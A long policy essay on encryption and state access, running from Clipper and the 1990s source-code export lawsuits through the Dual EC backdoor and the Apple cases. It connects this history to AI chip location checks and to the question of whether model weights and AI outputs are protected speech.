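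The National Research Council's 1996 study, which Congress had requested, gave this policy little support. The committee concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the harm to police and intelligence work, and that no law should bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of it. It advised the government to try escrow in its own offices first and not to promote it aggressively to others, because nobody had experience with large-scale escrow. Most members had received classified briefings, yet the committee found that the country could debate the policy properly without secret information. This undercut the argument that critics would change their minds if they knew what officials knew.

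In 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Diffie, Rivest, Schneier and Blaze, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They examined what it would take to build a key recovery system, leaving aside whether officials could be trusted with it. The government wanted access at any hour, without the user's knowledge, to the messages of people all over the world. Recovery centres would therefore have to handle enormous numbers of keys and quickly verify requests from thousands of police forces, while keeping out thieves and impostors. They concluded that such a system would be less secure and more expensive than ordinary encryption, and that nobody knew how to build one safely on that scale.

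They also argued that police and businesses wanted different things. A company may need a spare key to its stored files in case an employee dies or forgets a password. It has little use for a spare key to a telephone call, because if the encryption fails the caller can ring again. Well-designed systems destroy the key when the call ends so nobody can steal it later, whereas key recovery would have kept it available. Business demand for backup keys therefore did little to justify a system built for wiretaps.

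Key recovery ended when the government relaxed the export rules at the end of the decade. In 2011, Blaze thought police had lost less than they had feared. In the then-latest annual count, police encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 wiretap cases, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Investigators could often get messages from a suspect's computer before encryption or after decryption. The figures exclude wiretaps that police never requested because they expected encryption, and they predate the spread of messaging apps that encrypt by default.

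### Location checks for AI chips

Clipper came up again in 2025, in a dispute over AI chips. The United States had restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers were evading the controls. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate of 100,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a plausible range from tens of thousands to a million. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. A House proposal went further and would have stopped diverted chips from starting up, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*.

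Chinese officials took notice and, at the end of July, summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argued that a built-in shut-off would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and used Clipper as its example of how such schemes fail.

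The comparison works well for remote shut-off. Someone who stole the ability to disable chips could attack hospitals and data centres anywhere, much as a thief with the Clipper database could have listened to every user. The Chinese summons also showed that foreign customers might distrust American hardware on suspicion alone. But Nvidia got the history partly wrong. It wrote that researchers had found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with Clipper's software, whereas Blaze's forgery helped users keep the government out.

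Supporters of the bill reply that finding a chip is different from reading its owner's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that Clipper existed to expose private conversations, while a location check would show only roughly where a chip was, not what it was computing. Nvidia could add the check to existing chips with a software update.

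The usual proposal relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which answers using a secret key stored inside it. If the reply arrives after time $t$ and signals travel at speed $v$, the chip's distance $d$ from the server can be no more than

$$d \le \frac{vt}{2}.$$

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server gets a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a query, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of it. Using several servers can narrow down the area. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. To make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore, he would have to extract its key, which takes highly specialised tools, and use it to reply from Singapore.

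Like Clipper, this system depends on a device in the hands of someone who may want to defeat it. The government is better placed this time, because it can tell at once when a chip stops answering location checks, whereas police would have discovered a forged Clipper field only when they tried to decrypt a call. Inspectors still have to follow up, since a missed check does not show where the chip has gone. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that location checks were affordable and would generate leads against smugglers, but had significant shortcomings that the debate had neglected. It recommended that a trusted third party run the servers. That would again concentrate sensitive information in one place, although losing a list of chip locations is much less dangerous than losing a list of keys.

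The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Commerce Department would have to require some means of detecting diverted chips within a year of enactment. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the department could choose periodic inspections instead of electronic checks, and warns that smugglers could prepare for inspections they expected. The bill also says that it may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this an explicit ban, but the words it quotes only prevent the Act from being used to demand a kill switch. A company could still install one, and Congress could still require one later.

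The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing.

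The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December. The same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

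Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced its own location check. Cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips will have to run Nvidia software that verifies where the chips are, for audits by the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). In its 2025 post, Nvidia had distinguished hardware backdoors from "optional software features, controlled by the user", but the software is no longer optional for these customers.

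## The lawsuits over publishing encryption code

Under the export rules, officials treated posting a program on the internet as exporting it, because foreigners could download it, so a teacher who wanted to share a cipher needed the same permission as a software company. Three Americans sued in 1995 and 1996, arguing that this requirement was a prior restraint on speech. They were the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, the network engineer Philip Karn and the law professor Peter Junger, none of whom sued on behalf of a company. Software firms had far more money at stake, but they also needed the licensing office's goodwill when they sought a license for their next product.

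All three cases depended on what a program is. Programmers write source code in a language that other programmers can read, and a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer carries out. Source code can therefore explain a method to people, as the plaintiffs stressed, and can also make a machine perform it once translated, as the government stressed.

### Karn's book and disk

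Karn asked the State Department in 1994 about exporting *Applied Cryptography* and a disk with the same code, hoping to expose what he considered a silly rule. The department allowed the book to be exported but classed the disk as a munition. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued in September 1995.

In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected all of Karn's claims. Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the Munitions List, which left only the constitutional arguments. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the code and its explanatory comments were speech, but he thought this made no difference because the government wanted to control the disk for what it could do, not for any idea on it.

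American courts apply intermediate scrutiny to rules that restrict speech only as a side effect. Under the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card, such a rule must lie within the government's powers, serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and restrict speech no more than that interest requires. Rules aimed at the content of speech usually face strict scrutiny, which they seldom survive.

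Karn argued that the export ban protected nothing, since foreigners could already get the same ciphers from the book or the internet. Richey replied that the court "will not scrutinize the President's foreign policy decision". This left little of the *O'Brien* test, because the judge deferred to the President on the one point that Karn seriously disputed. Richey thought the government could treat the book and the disk differently because Karn had conceded that typing or scanning the printed code took more time and effort than using the disk.

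Karn also cited internal government memoranda that questioned the export rules on technical data, which the Justice Department had called unconstitutional in 1978. Richey would not consider the memoranda, because the State Department had classed the disk as software and never applied the technical-data rules to it.

Karn appealed, but President Clinton moved export control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department before the appeals court ruled. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), an unpublished order that set no precedent, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the lower court. The Commerce Department also refused to let Karn export the disk. Richey had died, and his successor on the case agreed in February 1999 to hold a hearing on the evidence (Karn, *The Applied Cryptography Case*, 1999). Then the rules of January 2000 allowed the export of published source code, and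 Karn let the court dismiss his suit as moot. He wrote on his website, in *Only Americans Can Type!* (2000), that this was less satisfying than winning, but "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted". His lawyers had worked for free.

### Bernstein's cipher

Bernstein's program, Snuffle, began partly as a joke at the rules' expense. They controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output of fixed length that nobody can practically reverse. Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, thought the distinction absurd because a hash function $H$ can do a cipher's work. In a simple version, two people share a secret key $k$. The sender hashes it with a value $t$ that both know and that changes each time, then combines the result with a piece of the message, $m$:

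$$c = m \oplus H(k, t).$$

The recipient computes the same hash and combines it with $c$ to get $m$ back. Snuffle used a hash function in a similar way, and its source code took up fewer than four printed pages. Bernstein left out the hash function, so the program could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his encryption program, his academic paper about it and a set of instructions in English. Officials decided that he needed one for all three. They dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, four months after he sued.

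Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court in San Francisco ruled in 1996 that source code was speech. That December she held that the State Department's licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The Commerce Department issued replacement rules the same month, and Patel struck those down too in August 1997. She ordered the department to stop enforcing them, but a stay kept her order from taking effect during the government's appeal.

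A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit decided *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) by two votes to one. The government did not seriously deny that cryptographers used source code to express ideas. It argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without telling the user anything. A State Department official had described the NSA's view in a sworn statement, which said that officials should control encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does".

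Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, answered that a computer cannot run source code until someone compiles it, and that programmers also write it for people to read. Cryptographers used it much as mathematicians use equations. She also rejected the idea that any function, however slight, could cancel constitutional protection. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to license speech.

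The licensing rules then failed for reasons that had little to do with code. Under *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, a licensing scheme for speech needs a firm time limit and prompt review by a court, and the censor may have to go to court to justify the ban. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide an application or pass it to the President, who had no deadline. Rejected applicants could not go to court, and officials had no clear criteria to follow. The government did not try to show that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately harm national security, which might have justified even a prior restraint.

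Judge T. G. Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein himself used code to teach, but thought most people wanted encryption code in order to encrypt. He therefore saw exporting it as more like supplying a tool than handing out a leaflet, and thought the rules, which did not restrict printed articles, were aimed at the tool. Nelson would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unlawful when applied to him, but not that they were invalid for everyone. Under that approach, other programmers would each have needed to bring their own lawsuit.

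Even the majority ruled narrowly, expressly leaving object code undecided and not holding that all software is expressive. The government might also have met many of the court's objections by adding deadlines, criteria and a right to go to court, while still requiring licences.

The decision lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and in April the appeals court sent the case back to Patel (Brausch, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, 2016).

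Bernstein continued his lawsuit because he thought the new rules were still too strict. At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them. For example, researchers collaborating at a conference would not have to e-mail officials whenever they changed an algorithm. In 2003, eleven years after Bernstein first asked for permission, Patel relied on these promises and dismissed the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. She said he could return to court if the government threatened to enforce them against him. "I hope the government sticks to its promises and leaves me alone," he said in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003).

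### Junger's course website

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, and wanted to post online encryption programs he had written to show students how computers work. In June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify them. The department replied that four of the five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but might need a licence to export the same chapter as a computer file.

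The trial judge, James Gwin, ruled against him in 1998. Gwin reasoned that people nearly always exported encryption code to give others the ability to encrypt, not to communicate ideas, and that such software was no different from encryption hardware.

In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed the trial judge in *Junger v. Daley*. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The code's function became relevant later, when a judge decided how far the government could regulate it. The government would then have to prove that the harm it feared was real and that the rule would reduce it. This was much more demanding than Richey's approach, though the judges agreed that national security could outweigh free speech.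 They did not decide whether it did in this case, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new rules.

Junger settled because he did not want to risk the victory he had, though he still thought the new rules were constitutionally questionable, as he explained in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*. His is the only one of the three cases in which an appeals court's ruling on speech still stands. That ruling established that source code is protected speech, but it did not establish that the export controls were unlawful. No appeals court issued a final judgment striking them down.

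### What the lawsuits changed

The government's first big concession, moving encryption licensing to the Commerce Department, owed little to the courts. In a 2002 brief, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, government lawyers pointed out that Clinton had announced the move three weeks before Patel's ruling of December 1996, and that the new rules kept largely the same licensing policy. Officials had some warning, because Patel had held earlier that year that source code was speech, but they evidently did not feel obliged to change the substance of the policy.

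The later concessions went well beyond what the plaintiffs had asked for. The lawsuits concerned published source code, but companies won the right to export finished products with keys of any length. When the administration freed 56-bit products from export controls in September 1998, two of the three trial judges had upheld the controls. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) traces the final rules to a long struggle between the computer industry and the government. Online commerce and industry pressure would probably have brought about most of the relaxation without any litigation.

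The lawsuits are a more likely cause of the exception for published source code. The exception gave Karn, Bernstein and Junger almost exactly what they had demanded, and software companies needed it less because they mostly sold object code. The timing also fits. In May 1999 FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) predicted that the Ninth Circuit's ruling would force the administration and Congress to rethink encryption policy if it survived, but called that "a huge 'if'". The administration announced its retreat four months later, while the case was still before the court. A loss on rehearing could have set a binding precedent against license requirements for other kinds of technical information, so the government had good reason to settle the matter by changing the rules. No document in the public record of the cases proves that this was the motive.

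Changing the rules also hurt the plaintiffs. It sent Karn's case back to the lower courts in 1997, and Bernstein's in 2000, just as appeals judges were about to consider them. Each man eventually got permission to publish, but neither won a judgment that would stop a later administration from trying to restrict publication again.

### Are model weights speech?

Arguments about publishing AI models now usually start with the encryption cases. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that releasing them lets other people reuse, modify and adapt the model. No court appears to have decided whether weights are speech.

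In 2024, when the Commerce Department asked for comments on AI models with published weights, civil-society groups led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. They relied on the rulings that source code is speech. *Public Interest Comment* (2024), from the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours open models, likewise argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power over publishing and using them. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published a reply disputing that there is a general First Amendment right to publish weights.

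Model weights differ from source code in the respect that persuaded the Ninth Circuit. Fletcher protected Snuffle because cryptographers could read it and learn a method from it. Nobody writes a model's weights line by line, and people can't learn much by reading them. Printed at a thousand numbers to the page, a model with 100 billion weights would fill 100 million pages, while Snuffle would fill fewer than four. The code that trains a model is much closer to what Bernstein wanted to publish, so a court could easily protect that code but not the weights.

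Supporters of a right to publish have two good answers. The first is that researchers use software to study weights and find out how a model works. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a program that unlocked DVDs, another appeals court extended protection even to object code because programmers could understand it. The second is that a digital music file, like a set of weights, is a long list of numbers that means nothing to a reader and does nothing until a machine plays it, yet nobody doubts that music is speech. A language model learns from text and produces text, so on this view its weights are closer to a recording than to an engine. Lawfare has published a related, broader argument that rules aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny.

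But a recording contains a particular performance that someone chose to make. A developer does not know what a model will write, and the same weights can produce a poem, a working program or commands that operate other software. The analogy is more persuasive for a model that only writes prose than for one that acts as an agent.

In the most important recent ruling, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit unanimously held that code can be speech, but that purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use is not. The case concerned a 2018 New Jersey law that made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state computer files for 3D-printing guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, had argued that all code is speech. The judges faulted *Junger* for relying on the mere possibility of expression. They argued that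 a program, unlike a musical score, can have a purely functional use, and that the Constitution does not protect an act such as robbing a bank just because it would teach someone how to do it.

According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), the court set out a five-factor test for deciding which code qualifies as protected speech. Whoever claims protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Defense Distributed lost because it had not said enough about what its files expressed. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nonetheless argued that the decision had improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, if judges find it expressive enough. Defense Distributed petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court for review in August (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026), and in September the justices told New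 Jersey to respond (Edwards, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, 2026).

Under that approach, the same weights could be speech in one setting and not in another. A university group that released a model so that others could examine its inner workings would have a reasonable claim to speech protection, while a company that shipped the weights to a customer to run a call centre would have almost none. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) approaches the question through the distinctions used in the encryption cases, between function and expression and between conduct and speech.

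A ruling that weights are speech would not guarantee a right to publish them. The *Corley* judges protected the DVD program as speech but upheld the law against distributing it, because Congress had targeted what the program did. A rule against releasing weights that could help someone build a weapon would probably face the same intermediate scrutiny. Under *Junger* the government would need evidence of the danger, and under *Bernstein*'s reasoning a licensing scheme would need deadlines and access to a court. Those protections are still valuable because without them officials could refuse a licence indefinitely, as they could in the 1990s, and a developer would have to rely on the licensing statute for any remedy.

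### Firms that sell access and publish nothing

Many developers of the most capable models keep the weights secret and have customers send questions to the company's servers. A right to publish weights does little for a company that does not want to publish its own and may prefer that competitors cannot publish theirs. If the government stopped such a company from copying its weights to a data centre abroad, the company would struggle to argue that the transfer was communication, because nobody at the other end is supposed to read the weights.

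The company has a better argument that the First Amendment protects what its models write. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that in 2025 the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, and the case then settled. Lyons thinks many outputs qualify. So does TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), which calls the judge's doubts contrary to law and logic. Judges will have many chances to decide, because one tracker lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, according to the Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI*. Most concern injuries to users, so the law on state control of AI may come largely from disputes that do not involve security agencies.

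If a model's outputs are speech, a rule requiring official approval before it could discuss encryption would closely resemble the licensing scheme in *Bernstein*. But the protection may not extend to everything a model produces. The *Corley* judges held that instructions addressed only to a computer are never protected. A model's explanation of a security flaw to a customer is plausibly speech, but the commands it sends to a server to exploit the flaw operate a machine. As companies sell more work of the second kind, a free-speech defence will cover less of their business.

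Companies can also challenge laws that compel them to speak. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. In March 2026, a judge refused to block the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on its First Amendment claim, the Institute for Law & AI reported. xAI appealed. Courts have usually let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts, but recent decisions have made that less certain. Lawfare warns that the same disclosure rule's chances in court can now vary widely depending on which test a judge chooses.

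A company's own public statements are the easiest case, since nobody disputes that they are speech. Anthropic relied on this in 2026 when it accused the government of retaliation. That claim did not require a court to decide whether model weights, code or a chatbot's answers are speech.

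## Covert weakening and compelled assistance after 2000

The export rules of January 2000 let American companies sell strong encryption almost anywhere, and Washington never brought back the limits on key length. But intelligence agencies and police forces still wanted to read what the encryption protected, so governments turned to methods that customers could not easily see. The NSA secretly promoted a weak standard, while courts and ministers ordered individual companies to help and usually barred them from disclosing the orders.

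### A random-number generator with a hidden key

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers. If an attacker can predict those numbers, even a long key gives no protection. A computer normally gathers a little true randomness from its hardware and stretches it into a long stream using an algorithm with a secret internal number called its state. When two machines set up a secure connection, they send some of the stream openly over the network and use some of it to make secret keys. The open part must therefore reveal nothing about the state.

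Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) was one such algorithm. It used an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Multiplying a point by a whole number $n$ means adding $n$ copies of it. A computer can do this quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to find $n$ from the original point and the result.

The standard fixed two points, $P$ and $Q$. When the state was $s$, the generator did two things:

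1. It calculated $sQ$ and released most of that point's first coordinate as random output.
2. It calculated $sP$ and used that point's first coordinate as the next state.

Some number $d$ always exists for which $P = dQ$. If the designer picks the two points at random, nobody knows $d$. But a designer can also choose $d$ first and build the points around it. Anyone who knows $d$ and sees the output can reconstruct the point $sQ$ and multiply:

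$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.$$

That gives the next state, from which the attacker can compute the numbers that follow. The generator omitted 16 of the 256 bits from each output, so the attacker might have to try up to 65,536 candidates, which takes a computer very little time. Anyone who does not know $d$ still has to solve the original hard problem.

Lotus had given the NSA a similar private advantage in 1996, but had told its customers about it.

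### How Dual EC became a standard

The NSA took Dual EC to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) before taking it to NIST. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) calls this a clever move. Academic cryptographers scrutinise NIST's proposals closely, but few universities paid for ANSI membership, and ISO admits only national bodies.

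ISO already had its own draft on random numbers, which 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved. According to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), the United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that contained the Dual EC algorithm. (Bernstein is the same Daniel Bernstein who had sued over Snuffle.) In 2005, ISO adopted a standard that included Dual EC.

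John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked in October 2004 where $Q$ came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that $Q$ could have been generated so that nobody held such a key, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was "not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood why this mattered. In one internal draft he noted the limits of his expertise and asked "the NSA guys" to check the mathematics.

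Two employees of Certicom, a Canadian company, had found the possible back door in Dual EC by January 2005, and the company applied for a patent on it. In 2006 researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the algorithm's output was measurably biased, a serious fault in a random-number generator. It was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives. The NSA told NIST that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and needed certification for devices that already used them. NIST approved Dual EC in June 2006 as one of four options. An appendix to the standard explained how users could generate their own points but advised against it, and products that used such points could not get federal certification.

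In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible back door in a short conference talk. Schneier warned the public not to use the algorithm under any circumstances. NIST answered that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and left the standard unchanged. Kostyuk and Landau point out that NIST should have asked whether someone could corrupt the algorithm, instead of looking for evidence that someone had.

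In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. According to the *New York Times*, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the flaw in Dual EC, and described its campaign to get the standard adopted as "a challenge in finesse". NIST reopened the standard for comment five days after the first reports and soon advised against using Dual EC. The following April, NIST (2014) dropped it from the draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. The final version, issued a year later, kept the other three generators.

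Nobody outside the NSA has published $d$, so the evidence is still circumstantial. Dickie George, the former NSA official who had reconstructed the agency's part in DES, offered an innocent explanation in 2014. He said he had told the standards writers that nobody else would choose something so ugly and slow, and that other users could use any points they liked. He also challenged critics to show that the attack worked in practice.

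Bernstein and other researchers did so that year by replacing the official points in four software libraries with points whose $d$ they knew, then attacking ordinary secure web connections. With 16 processors, they broke one library's connections in under three seconds and most of the others in one to three hours. George's claim about other points was also misleading, because of the certification rule. A secret payment to make Dual EC popular would be very hard to reconcile with his expectation that nobody would use it.

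### RSA's contract

Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported for Reuters that RSA Security had received $10 million to make the NSA's generator the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies built into their own products, citing two people familiar with the contract. RSA Security was the successor to the firm that had owned the 40-bit ciphers of the 1990s. Gruber (2013) quoted a passage stating that the sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year, and thought nobody would trust the company again.

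Two days later RSA (2013) "categorically" denied having made a secret contract to put a known flawed generator into its products. The company said it chose Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and relied on NIST once doubts arose in 2007. In February 2014 its chairman told a conference that RSA's work for the NSA had been on the public record for nearly a decade (ASIS, *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference*, 2014).

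None of this denied the payment. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, accepted in an analysis that RSA probably did not know of the flaw when it signed. But NIST's approval could explain only why RSA kept Dual EC as an option after 2007, not why RSA left it as the default for six more years, because NIST had never recommended that.

The NSA does not seem to have threatened RSA or NIST. It paid RSA and advised NIST, so this was deception more than coercion, and it worked because both organisations trusted the agency's expertise. IBM had also taken the NSA's advice on DES and was not free to explain it, but it at least knew why the tables had changed.

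Kostyuk and Landau found that within a few years cryptographers around the world largely trusted NIST's standards again, partly because NIST had worked openly with them for fifteen years and partly because no other body could replace it.

### Yahoo and Lavabit

Unlike users of a standard that the NSA has secretly influenced, a company that receives an order knows what the government wants. In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let officials direct American companies to hand over the messages of people believed to be abroad, without a separate warrant for each person. Yahoo refused to comply, arguing that the directives violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

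The case went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. It ordered Yahoo to comply in April 2008. When Yahoo still held out, the government asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. After $n$ weeks the company would have owed

$$\$1.75 \text{ million} \times (2^n - 1),$$

or about $26 million after four weeks and $446 million after eight. Yahoo gave in while it appealed, and in August it lost the appeal too. Its lawyers had not seen some of the material that the judges relied on.

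The appeal court published an edited version of its ruling in January 2009 without Yahoo's name. The company could not identify itself until 2013, and the public learned of the threatened fines only in 2014. In the meantime, customers who might have rewarded Yahoo for its resistance could not know how hard it had fought. Other firms that received directives could study the published ruling, but they could not ask Yahoo about it or join forces with it.

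Lavabit was an e-mail service in Texas with about 400,000 users, including Snowden. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order for data about a single account, but not the contents of its messages. When Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, the government demanded the private keys that protected every customer's connection. Levison offered to write software that would collect only the data on the target. Prosecutors refused, partly because they would have had to trust him to collect it.

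When he was ordered to produce the keys, he handed them over on paper, in type so small that the FBI called it illegible. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied them in electronic form, which he did after two days. On 8 August he shut the company down, telling customers that he could not legally explain why. Silent Circle, another secure-communications firm, closed its e-mail service within a day, although it had received no order.

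Levison ended the surveillance of his customers' future messages by closing his business. A public company with hundreds of millions of users could hardly do the same. Levison also got no ruling on whether the government may demand a single key that decrypts every customer's connections. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding because he had not properly raised his main arguments before the trial judge. He had no lawyer for part of the case, a disadvantage when an order is secret and the deadlines are short.

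### The locked iPhone

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work, but did not know the passcode. Apple had given investigators backups from its servers, but it could not read the phone because since 2014 its software had tied the encryption of most data to the owner's passcode.

In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a special version of the operating system. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. The software would stop the phone from erasing its data after ten wrong guesses, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter them by computer. Each guess took about 80 milliseconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would take

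$$10{,}000 \times 0.08 \text{ s} = 800 \text{ s},$$

or 13 minutes. A six-character code of digits and small letters could have held out for more than five years. The order would therefore not have broken the phone's encryption, only removed what made a short code safe.

Apple refused in an open letter to its customers. It estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks, a small burden for a company of its size. It objected mainly to the precedent, since police forces with other locked phones were waiting for the result. It also argued that an order to write code was compelled speech, and cited the encryption cases of the 1990s. Prosecutors replied that they wanted help with only one phone, a dead terrorist's, under court supervision, and that Apple could keep the software.

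No court settled whether the government could compel Apple to help unlock a phone. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drugs case, but that ruling did not bind the court in California. On 21 March 2016, a day before the California hearing, the government asked for a delay, and a week later it dropped the case because an outside party had opened the phone. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not asked all its own specialists and suppliers for help before it told the court that only Apple could provide it. One supplier had nearly finished developing a way to open the phone. Some officials evidently wanted a legal precedent as well as access to the phone, though the inspector general did not find that the FBI had knowingly misled the court.

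Apple had money and a famous name, and unlike Yahoo and Lavabit, it could make its case in public. Prosecutors had chosen to seek the order in open court, on facts they expected the public to find sympathetic.

### Britain's notice to Apple

British law gives companies much less freedom. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which obliges a company to maintain the ability to carry out warrants. This can include the ability to remove encryption the company has applied. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance. The company may not reveal that the notice exists without permission, as Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape*.

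On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a notice covering users worldwide. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage. By default Apple holds keys to most of what its customers store there and can give police a readable copy. With the setting on, the keys to backups, photos and notes exist only on the customer's devices. Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users that month, according to Six Colors' *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand* (2026), and went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national-security cases.

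This time Apple had the Trump administration's support. President Trump compared the demand to what one hears about China, and the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop it. The *Financial Times* then reported a new order, issued in September and believed to cover only British users. Apple's first claim lapsed after what the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) called a change of circumstances, and the company brought a second in July 2026. Two American legislators complained to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

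For almost two years, British ministers would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. The tribunal rejected that position on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that Apple had received one. It inferred that officials had authorised some of the press briefings about the notice, so confirming it would tell hostile states little they did not already know. According to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the government had also produced no assessment showing that earlier disclosures in the case had caused harm. Keenan and Basri describe this as the first time a British court had publicly confirmed such an order against the government's wishes.

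The notice's contents are still secret, and the tribunal will not consider whether the notice is lawful until the first half of 2027. At the end of November 2026, new British users could not turn on the setting, but people who already had it on still had it. Apple had said they would eventually have to switch it off to keep using iCloud, but anoni.net's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) found that the company had set no deadline.

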